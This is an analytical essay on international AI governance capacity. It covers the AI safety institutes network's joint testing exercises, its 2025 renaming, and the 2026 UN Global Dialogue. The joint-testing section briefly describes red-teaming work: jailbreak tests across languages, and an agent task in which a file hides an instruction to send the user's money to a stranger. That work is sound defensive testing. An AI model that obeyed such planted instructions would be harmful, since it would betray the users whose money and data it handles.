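Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, based on the statement of intent signed there. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that Germany and Italy signed the statement but take part only through the EU, and that Kenya, which was not a signatory, joined later.

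The network works on how to test AI systems, so it needs people who do the testing, whereas many forums can manage with a diplomat or policy official who has read the brief. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected most attendees at the first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, to be technical and scientific staff rather than diplomats. The institutes were small and were also testing models for their own governments, so staff who spent a week comparing methods with another institute had a week less for that testing.

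### CSIS's advice before the first meeting

In a paper for CSIS, Allen and Adamson asked what the network's members wanted to achieve and by when, how they would work together, and how the network would fit in with other forums.

On the network's goals, Allen and Adamson argued that cooperation takes at least staff time, and possibly money, so the members should look for projects with a good return. The members could not cooperate on every part of AI safety and should carry out a few specific projects well. Allen and Adamson suggested starting with a research agenda and a public statement of the network's purpose, with the San Francisco meeting and the Paris summit as deadlines. The members should then work towards a common approach to testing, beginning by agreeing on definitions of terms such as red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

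Allen and Adamson recommended that the network's members meet about every six months, exchange researchers because that is fairly cheap, and present results at the AI summits. They thought influence should go to the members that contribute the most staff and money. Allen and Adamson, who work in Washington, hoped this would be the United States, but added that it should earn the position.

The network should supply the technical knowledge that other forums lack and avoid repeating their work. It should be open to new members, but they should first show a minimum level of expertise, since a member that cannot contribute still takes up the others' time. Requests for technical help have continued, and Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposed linking the institutes with the UN's Scientific Panel to work out what to measure and how. That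 would give the panel better evidence on testing, but the same testers would have to provide it.

Allen and Adamson also expected cooperation to save time, because institutes that share their research don't all have to do the same research. How much time it saves depends on what the members would have done alone. In a hypothetical case, one institute needs 100 working days to develop a new safety test. If all ten members need the test and each develops its own, they spend 1,000 days. If one member leads and the other nine each give 20 days to translation, checking and calls, the total is 280. But if only two of the ten would have developed the test anyway, working separately would take 200 days. The joint project would then take 80 days more, though it may produce a better test and eight of the members will know more than before.

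### Ways of sharing the work

Specialisation would save the most time in principle. The think tank The Future Society argued for it in *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. One institute might concentrate on responding to incidents and another on technical evaluations, and each would use the other's results. They would also compete less for the same few recruits. In 2024, however, CSIS thought it was too early to assign roles and worried that giving every member its own project would scatter effort and put pressure on new institutes before they were ready. It suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes take on more for the time being, while newer members such as Kenya and Australia contributed in specialised ways.

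The Future Society warned in its proposal that if institutes rely too much on one another in critical areas, a political shift or diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation and leave them without the work they had counted on.

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reversed the decision in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

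Any member that had relied on Britain to test unreleased American models would have been exposed for those weeks. Keeping its own testers would not have helped much, because they would have needed the same models from the same companies. Spare staff protect a country when a partner stops doing the work, but they are little use when the partner cuts off access.

Under mutual recognition, one institute would test a model and the others would accept the result, which would spare institutes and companies repeated tests. Adan, Guest and Araujo saw two difficulties with sharing results. Companies give models to institutes voluntarily and might stop if the findings went to ten governments. Some findings, such as how well a model helps with cyberattacks, bear on national security, and governments may not want to share them with every member. Mutual recognition would also require institutes to get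 similar results from similar tests, and in the network's first joint exercise they did not always do so.

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and a duty to take part in everything. Countries just starting out would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and other governments could be observers. A small team could then skip most meetings without neglecting its duties, but it would have no vote. The network's publications from 2026 list all ten members without any ranking.

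Working groups would save much of the same staff time with less argument about status. Only members with an interest in a subject and staff to spare would work on it. Adan, Guest and Araujo distinguished permanent groups from groups that disband when a project ends, and the network's joint tests have been closer to the second kind.

A secretariat would take over organising, circulating papers and keeping records, none of which requires expertise in testing models. In 2024 the British and American institutes were doing this work informally, with help from other parts of their governments. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a small joint secretariat with permanent British and American posts and one to three rotating ones, and suggested joint funding to relieve individual institutes. The Future Society compared three ways to host a secretariat. Rotating it among members shares the burden but loses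 experience at each handover. A single host country gives continuity, though other members may suspect it of bias. An international organisation could offer stable funding and wider credibility, but its procedures are slow and it might pay less attention to the most advanced AI.

### Three joint tests

The network published three joint tests in its first nine months. The table draws on the test reports and on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which records each member's role.

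| Exercise | What the members tested | Leading members | Other members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | One model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None recorded |
| Second, February 2025 | Two models' responses to harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Australia |
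| Third, July 2025 | AI agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information in nine languages; cybersecurity | Singapore (fraud and information), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

In the first exercise, technical staff from the three leading institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and met weekly. They knew the mathematics questions were too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but they wanted to find out whether three competent teams would get the same result. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore initially measured 89.9 per cent correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. After exchanging code and logs, the teams traced the gap to differences in their limits on the length of the model's output and in how their software extracted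 the answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

On reading comprehension, the scores ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States. They differed because the American team had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake this time. An institute that accepted another's score without knowing about such choices could badly misjudge a model, so mutual recognition would have to cover methods as well as results.

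*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, much larger exercise, in which the members newly translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models on five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and violent crime. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A third AI model graded the answers, and native speakers in the institutes then checked them.

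Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, a model might give a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The AI grader was useful but not good enough to use alone. It disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative, since they come from a single run in each language and, in most languages, only a few reviewers.

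In the third exercise, the members tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as finding a fake passport, or reading a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no harm outside the test. Building on the second exercise, the members used two AI graders instead of one and had the human reviewers record more about each answer. The graders still disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader. The members had identified weaknesses in the second exercise and acted on them in the third, five months later, which is good evidence of follow-through.

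The contributor lists are also unusually direct evidence of how few people do this work. The report on the second exercise lists 46 people, the report on the third lists 70, and 33 people appear in both. South Korea's seven contributors and Kenya's four were the same people each time. Britain, with the largest institute, supplied four people for the second exercise and eleven different people for the third. Most members evidently had few others to send, though keeping the same people also has advantages, since they already know the method. The lists don't show how many hours anyone worked.

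The members divided the work, although nobody had formally assigned specialities. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain helped lead all three exercises and that the leaders ran the main tests. Canada and Kenya translated, reviewed and analysed answers, and Kenya also wrote new fraud tasks, but there is no record of either running a model. The records can't show whether the two countries preferred this arrangement, and the reports may omit some of the smaller contributors' work.

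This arrangement lets a country add a language to an international safety test with a handful of native speakers who understand AI, and without buying computing power. By the arithmetic above, however, the language tests probably didn't save the members much time, because few institutes would have tested ten languages alone. Instead, the members gained a test that none of them could easily have run alone. Members that only translate and review also learn less about running tests, so they still depend on the leaders. In the third exercise, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues point out, and the people best able to notice such errors had the least control over the grading tools.

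### A new name and a narrower task

In December 2025 the network adopted its present name, dropping the word "safety", and made the British institute its coordinator. The United States had been its first chair. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and did not mention a shortage of staff.

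The network began with a wider agenda. According to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024), the San Francisco meeting covered synthetic content such as deepfakes, the testing of AI models, and risk assessment. Governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content. By 2026 the network was publishing on evaluation, and synthetic content had disappeared from its main texts. Risk assessment remained only as the question of whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm.

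The members announced the new name after meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They also met alongside ICML, another large AI conference, in Vancouver in July 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026. Many of the researchers and company staff whom the institutes want to consult attend these conferences, and presumably some of the institutes' own staff do too, so one trip can cover both the conference and the members' meeting. Meeting there saves less for a country whose testers would not otherwise have travelled. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed nine members as represented in Vancouver, not including Kenya.

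In February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit, the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions from the San Diego discussions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes among the points of agreement that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. (UK AISI is the British institute.)

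Three members then took one open question each and published their answers by the Seoul meeting in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the software around a model. Canada argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold material that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. France considered what to do when time, computing power and expertise are short. It advised establishing which decision the test will inform, then starting with a quick version and going further only if that finds something. The announcement didn't mention answers to the other two questions, which were about theories of harm and how flexible templates for evaluation reports should be.

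This way of working suits small teams because one institute drafts each answer and issues it under its own name, without negotiating every sentence with nine others. The answers therefore don't commit the other members to anything.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for the Seoul meeting. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software or another AI model can grade. It builds heavily on draft guidance from NIST, so the members did not have to write everything themselves.

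### Whether the work became deeper

The 2026 guidance is far more specific than the principles the network agreed at its launch in 2024, which were that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Those principles are uncontroversial but too general to show a tester what to do. The guidance recommends, for instance, that evaluators set aside 20 to 30 per cent of the test questions while adjusting their prompts and use them only for the final result. Otherwise, evaluators may tune their prompts to the questions they report on. It also recommends checking a sample of an AI grader's decisions against human judgement, a precaution that the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

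The narrower task probably helped, because ten governments can agree on such details more easily for one common kind of test than for AI safety as a whole. But the joint tests, which came before the name change, had been just as technical. The network had also followed CSIS's advice to do a few specific projects from the start.

The guidance is detailed partly because it leaves out harder subjects. It does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI makes people better at dangerous tasks, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Evaluators need several of these to judge the severe risks that ministers discussed in Seoul in 2024. The guidance also excludes tests of agents, although much of its advice applies to them and the members had run one together a year earlier. The members plan to cover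 agents next.

There has also been less joint testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a fourth published exercise up to October 2026 and found none. In the year after July 2025, the network produced a list of principles, three essays and a guidance document. These may help more evaluators than another joint test would have, but writing about tests together takes members less effort than running them together. The network's work has gained depth, but only in a small area, and it is too soon to know how many evaluators will follow the guidance.

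### The change in American policy

The evidence more strongly links the network's new name and emphasis to a change in US policy than to a shortage of testers, although such a shortage would be a good reason to narrow the network's work.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name, six months before the network dropped the word from its own. He complained that national security had served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute's new tasks centred on voluntary standards, evaluation and American competitiveness. Hersey and Yoo (2025) presented the network's change as part of a trend in their headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*.

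NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US centre takes part in line with Lutnick's direction and the administration's AI Action Plan, to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST added that the points of agreement reflected much of the centre's own work. The later guidance also drew on NIST's draft.

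Washington was not the only influence, since the British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name before the network changed. The new remit dropped some of the network's original subjects but kept methods of measurement, which had been the subject of the first joint test in the last months of the Biden administration. Concern for different languages and cultures, prominent at the launch, also remained among the points of agreement in 2026.

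The shrinking American role in the joint tests is harder to interpret. The United States helped lead the first test, commented on cybersecurity for the second and was absent from the third, though it sent a representative to Vancouver the same month. The absence could be due to its institute's new political direction or to the layoffs its parent agency had faced that year, but no reason appears in government statements or the test reports.

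American policy is a better explanation than staff shortages for the network's new name and much of its choice of subjects. No member has publicly blamed staffing for the narrower remit, and removing a word from the name did not reduce the work. Scarce staff may have had more to do with how the members organised the remaining work: they divided the open questions, borrowed from NIST's draft and met where researchers were already gathering. It may also explain why there has been no fourth joint test, since the third needed 70 people from nine members.

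## The United Nations dialogue and the meetings of summer 2026

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, and limited both to civilian uses of AI. The Dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states. Unlike members of the network, participating states do not need people who can test AI models.

### What the Panel and the Dialogue require of governments

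Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Each year they write a summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They may not prescribe policy. Governments can nominate candidates, but after that they have little to do for the Panel except read its work and discuss it with the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

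The Dialogue takes up more of officials' time. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Delegations make statements and join thematic discussions with companies, researchers and civil society. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Because the summary belongs to the co-chairs, delegations don't have to negotiate it line by line. This saves them much work, but it also means no government has committed to anything in the text.

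The General Assembly provided no new money for a secretariat and asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources". The ITU and UNESCO later began coordinating a joint secretariat. The Assembly also encouraged, but did not require, governments and private donors to pay travel costs for delegates from developing countries.

### Preparing the first Dialogue

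The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. In the first half of 2026 they consulted governments and invited written submissions, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes. They circulated a draft note that grouped the General Assembly's seven themes into four clusters: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

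Diplomats in New York had other meetings about the Dialogue. On 5 February, ambassadors, senior diplomats and UN officials spent two hours discussing how to use the new bodies, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At fifteen minutes each, one person would need 375 hours, or about ten working weeks, to read them.

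Some of that work fell to very few people. Tammsaar thanked three colleagues by first name for 249 days of work in his closing speech, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the second afternoon, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. They must have started around the end of October 2025. López added that both missions were "quite small". These remarks are unusually direct evidence of the work needed to run an AI forum, although they leave out the staff of the joint secretariat.

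Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the questionnaire that the OECD (2026) filled in asked for up to four priorities from the list of themes. If governments received the same form, they could choose both, and "first" probably means chosen most often.

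The result also does not directly show that governments lack officials who know AI policy, because capacity-building in the resolution mainly means access to AI applications, computing power and related skills in developing countries. Some ministers in Geneva did link capacity-building to regulating AI. Lesotho's deputy prime minister argued that countries without skills, institutions and technical expertise cannot regulate AI effectively or help shape its global governance, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the first day. Namibia's technology minister hoped to see more trained regulators by the next Dialogue.

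### Six weeks of meetings

The table lists the main meetings from mid-June to late July 2026, most of them taken from the calendar that Tanner and colleagues compiled. WSIS is the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that began over twenty years ago. APEC is the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which has 21 member economies.

| Dates | Event | Place | Fit with the other events |
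|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Évian | Separate trip |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit on AI supply chains | Washington | Separate trip |
| About 1 July | Panel's preliminary report | – | Three working days before the Dialogue |
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue | Geneva | Deliberately beside AI for Good |
| 6–10 July | WSIS Forum | Geneva | Overlapped with the whole Dialogue |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good | Geneva | Overlapped with the Dialogue's second day |
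| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and a high-level governance meeting | Shanghai | A week after Geneva |
| 23–25 July | APEC digital and AI meetings | Shanghai | Three days after the conference |

The General Assembly had put the Dialogue beside AI for Good so that a delegation could attend all three Geneva events on one trip, but on 7 July all three were running at once. Even within the Dialogue, the discussions on AI's opportunities and on AI divides took place at the same hour on the first afternoon, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A country that wanted to follow both needed two people in Geneva able to do so. Holding the events together saved airfares and travel time but required more people that week.

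Officials could attend the Shanghai meeting after Geneva without a scheduling conflict, and China's industry minister invited the other delegations in his speech at the Dialogue. An official who accepted and stayed for APEC would have spent most of July at meetings or travelling between them. The network also met in Seoul that month, which took up the testers' time.

Canada, Japan and the United States belong to both the G7 and APEC. If they had sent officials to everything in Évian, Geneva and Shanghai, they would have had fifteen days of meetings in six weeks, not counting Washington, travel or preparation. South Korea, an APEC member that France had invited to Évian as a partner, would have had much the same schedule.

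### Whom governments sent

Four governments illustrate how differently countries treated these meetings. The ranks at the Dialogue come from its speakers.

| Government | Évian | Global Dialogue | Shanghai conference | APEC meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | G7 member | Senior adviser in the White House science office | Not known | Not known |
| China | Not a member | Minister of industry and information technology | Host | Host, with the industry ministry in charge of the ministerial meeting |
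| United Kingdom | G7 member | Minister for the Indo-Pacific and for equalities | Not known | Not a member |
| Namibia | Not a member | Minister of information and communication technology | Not known | Not a member |

The American speaker, Katie Strickland, had a much lower rank than most of those around her. In Geneva, she called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. An administration with that view has little reason to send a cabinet member to a UN meeting on governance. A shortage of senior officials is an unlikely reason for the choice of speaker, since the State Department had brought together 35 countries, including the United States, for a statement at its Pax Silica summit less than two weeks earlier.

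Britain's speaker was Seema Malhotra, a junior foreign minister, rather than Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. She spoke mostly about development, including British support for AI tools in African languages. India also sent a junior foreign minister, while Germany and Singapore sent their digital ministers. This fits only loosely with CSIS's observation in 2024 that diplomats often staff the big governmental initiatives. The speaker is only one member of a delegation, and Malhotra may have had technical staff with her.

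Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, gave her country's statement and then sat on the closing panel the same afternoon. Costa Rica's technology minister spoke for her country on the first day and reported back from the safety discussion on the second. The additional roles gave these small countries more influence than a single speech would have, but also took more of each minister's time.

The available evidence does not show whom most governments sent to the AI for Good, Shanghai and APEC meetings, so it is impossible to tell whether a country that sent a minister to Geneva sent a junior official to Shanghai, or nobody.

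Attendance at the Dialogue was high. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. Tammsaar's figure of 4,200 refers to registrations from nearly 170 member states, so a few governments may have registered but not attended. At least 30 member states had no delegation. The totals don't show whether these states lacked staff, money or interest.

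The countries that did come had little time to speak. The co-chairs allowed three minutes for most national statements and five for heads of state and a few others, after which the microphone cut off automatically. The timetable gave governments two hours on the first day and an hour and a half on the second, enough for 70 three-minute speeches with no pauses. The co-chairs ran out of time and apologised to the governments still waiting, whose officials might have spent weeks getting their statements approved. Those governments could send their statements by email.

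### What the meetings produced

The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, of which the most detailed on AI concerned children. It calls on companies to design systems that are safe from the start and adapt to the user's age, for instance by changing how a chatbot speaks to a child, and on governments to coordinate measures against AI-generated abuse images. This gives officials something specific to work on, although they still have to decide what is appropriate for, say, a ten-year-old. G7 digital ministers had also updated a reporting framework for AI developers in May, work in which the OECD plays a large part, but the leaders' texts did not mention it.

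The Dialogue's co-chairs published a summary in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw four areas of emerging convergence. Two were that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access, and that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. No government is likely to object to these points or to change its policy because of them. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

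The Dialogue's format and disagreements among governments are enough to explain why it stayed so general, even without a shortage of specialists. The General Assembly had asked for an exchange of views and a summary, and three-minute speeches leave no room for negotiation. Governments also disagree on basics, including human rights, and more technical staff would not have removed that disagreement. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. Uruguay's deputy ambassador had delivered the Group of 77's statement, so the same small mission presented one text that mentioned human rights and one that did not.

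AI for Good and the WSIS Forum had more practical programmes. A workshop at AI for Good continued the ITU's work on benchmarks, and a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool the world's resources for evaluating models. The initiative partly overlaps with the work of the network, which China does not belong to. Participants at the WSIS Forum worked on revised indicators and a new two-year reporting cycle. These should make follow-through easier to check, but they cover digital development in general rather than AI specifically.

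In Shanghai, Chinese authorities published a collection of successful AI applications and an action plan covering eight areas. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in 2025 and plans to base in the city. At a private discussion hosted by Tanner and colleagues' think tank on 23 July, speakers noted the organisation's lack of Western members and said it was more about appearances than clear commitments. APEC's digital ministers were due to issue a joint statement the same day.

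The Pax Silica summit in Washington had the narrowest subject and the most tangible result. The State Department followed it with a call for proposals worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a pilot project in Panama's ports to track shipments of chips and critical minerals. Unlike the UN, the department had money to spend and chose its partners. Even so, participants in the July discussion complained that Pax Silica lacked a public roadmap.

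Two of the summer's results will add to officials' workload. The Shanghai organisation will need delegates if enough countries ratify or join it. The ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission with about 44 members, including heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies and company executives. It held its first meeting on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Officials in Rwanda, Estonia, Namibia and the other countries involved will have to write briefs for their leaders.

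### One scientific report for everyone

Few governments have anyone who can review the research on all of AI's effects. The Panel does this once for all of them, and its preliminary report covers seven areas, including AI science, human rights and child safety. Officials can use some of the findings directly in a national brief. For example, the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for roughly 15 per cent, and the software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months.

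Delegations in Geneva, including those of the EU, Ireland, Luxembourg and Lesotho, referred to the report. The Group of 77 said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised all along. Participants in the July discussion thought it had helped widen the UN's debate beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

It probably saved little work before this first Dialogue because it came out only about three working days earlier. By then most governments must have drafted and cleared their statements. An official can add a sentence of welcome in minutes, but changing a position in response to new evidence means consulting the other ministries again.

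The Panel's report also saves officials less time because a similar report already exists. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Participants in the July discussion saw many of the same issues in both reports, including disruption of the labour market and biosecurity. Their agreement makes the findings more credible, but officials now have two long assessments to read. The Panel covers more subjects and has a mandate from every UN member, so a government short of time might reasonably use its report for most purposes and the other for the risks of advanced AI.

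The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Officials therefore still have to work out what the findings mean for their own law and budget, the task for which they most need expertise. A planned brief on how well different governance instruments work could help more than another survey of risks, but it will be hard to write. A member of the Panel's working group on governance told the Dialogue that researchers can hardly measure the real effects of governance and lack evidence from the Global South.

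Governments will save time only if they trust the Panel's work enough not to repeat it. In a Tech Policy Press article cited by Tanner and colleagues, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued within days that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. If many governments shared that doubt, they would have to check the findings themselves or ignore them. Public statements so far suggest that they do not share it, since even governments that disagree about human rights welcomed the report.

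### The Dialogue of Dialogues

The organisers reserved the last ninety minutes before the closing ceremony for a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues", on how the various AI processes relate to each other. This session could have been the most useful part of the meeting for overstretched officials, who need to know which forum will handle which task and which meetings they can skip.

The keynote speakers were Iceland's president, the president of Microsoft and a director of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international group of civil society organisations. Theofelus then joined a panel with the UN official Guy Ryder, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, two non-profits that work on AI. None of the seven represented the G7 presidency, the OECD, the network or Switzerland as the next summit host, so they could discuss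 coordination in general but could not agree on who would do what.

Ryder came closest to addressing the practical problem. He admitted that the UN had trouble keeping its own AI work coherent, and suggested that the Dialogue could be an annual point of reference for other processes such as the G7 and G20. APC (2026), the association's text of its speech, describes policy institutions as "already strained". The speaker, Raman Jit Singh Chima, urged delegates to learn from older digital forums. Each discussion cluster then had four minutes to report back. Statements from the floor, many about national programmes, took up most of the rest of the session.

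The meeting also produced more new proposals than connections between existing ones. Over the two days, Bahrain described preparatory work for a global AI treaty, Qatar announced a global coalition, Chile proposed an international network for testing AI under common rules, and Zimbabwe asked for mutual recognition of AI ethics standards. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a child safety pledge and said he would soon submit recommendations for a global AI fund. Some of these may be worthwhile, but each would need officials to design it and attend its meetings.

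The UN AI Resource Hub, a website that dates from December 2025, may do more to save officials time. It lists over 1,000 AI projects across the organisation. On the Dialogue's second day, UN agencies presented an expanded version with a page on training, fellowships and contact points, so an official looking for help can start in one place. The help itself is scattered. UN bodies reported 623 initiatives in a survey of capacity-building, and only 87 of them (14 per cent) involved more than one UN body. A ministry that wants assistance may have to deal with several agencies separately, each with its own forms and meetings.

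A submission hosted by the Internet Governance Forum, another UN process, asked the Dialogue to connect existing forums, including the summits, the OECD and several UN bodies, instead of creating parallel structures. A ninety-minute panel cannot do this, because the people who run those forums would have to compare their agendas and dates months before the meeting, and nothing in Geneva committed them to doing so.

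### Linking the Panel to the second Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026, 200 days before it closes. Tammsaar's colleagues had 249 days for the first Dialogue and did not have to produce an agreement.

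This time the co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into the UN's September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. At that review, the General Assembly can also decide whether and how to continue the Dialogue. Delegations could previously just deliver a speech, but now they will have to read drafts, consult their capitals and decide what they can accept, which missions with few staff find hardest.

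The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations and structure the meeting. Governments could then start with a shared description of each problem and spend their time deciding what to do about it. The Panel has started to publish its thematic briefs, and a brief of a few pages on child safety would be easier for a small team to use than the whole report.

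The co-chair of the safety discussion in Geneva relayed another suggestion, to match the Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four clusters. An official preparing for one cluster could then go directly to the relevant chapters and perhaps to the scientists who wrote them. The match would be fairly easy for safety and human rights. The cluster on AI divides has no obvious counterpart among the seven groups, although the Panel discusses the subject and governments chose that cluster most often. The Panel could assign the subject to a group or write a brief on it before May.

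Officials could also reuse more of their work if the themes stayed the same from one Dialogue to the next. But the current mandate covers only one more meeting, so the co-chairs can't promise governments that a plan extending beyond it will survive the review.

These proposals would mainly reduce preparation. They would not shorten negotiations between governments that disagree about goals, and the Panel has no mandate to settle such disagreements. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance without cooperation between the United States and China on particular issues. Common understandings on capacity-building seem achievable because so many governments made it a priority, but agreeing on the risks of advanced AI would be much harder.

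### A global framework within a year

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. In Geneva he had already asked for common safety baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking them, but had not set a deadline.

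The work would need technical staff to advise on which risks to cover and how an overseer could measure them, policy staff to compare the framework with domestic law, and diplomats to negotiate who the overseer will be and what powers it will have. Many of the technical staff already have work to do for the network, and the Paris Call had added to it two weeks earlier.

The year also includes the Dialogue in May, the Geneva AI summit in June and the review of the Global Digital Compact in September. Governments could save time by treating the common understandings as a first draft of the framework, so that their missions in New York would have one negotiation instead of two. But a dispute over AI risks might then delay agreement on capacity-building, the subject on which governments are closest to agreeing.

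Experience suggests that a year is a short deadline. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 missed their own deadline for risk thresholds, though that task was smaller and involved fewer countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline for almost all of the one-year period.

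## Governments with only a few AI officials

Some governments have one to five people for all their AI diplomacy. On the invented figures used earlier, an official has 88 days a year for international work, and serving one forum fully takes 60, including 25 for attendance. One official can therefore serve one forum fully and attend a second. If ministers add a third, attendance leaves her 13 days, too few to follow up on any of them. Two officials can belong to four forums and serve two of them fully, but at seven forums they spend 175 of their 176 days on attendance.

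This arithmetic leaves out other problems that very small teams have. The Global Dialogue in Geneva scheduled discussions at the same hour, and one person cannot follow two at once. If a country's only specialist changes jobs, it has nobody who knows the files until a successor has read them.

### Invitations, attendance and preparation

A government may have no influence on a forum's text because it was not invited, because it was invited but did not attend, or because it sent someone who was not prepared to argue over the wording. More staff would not help a government that was not invited, and travel funding would not help one whose delegate was unprepared.

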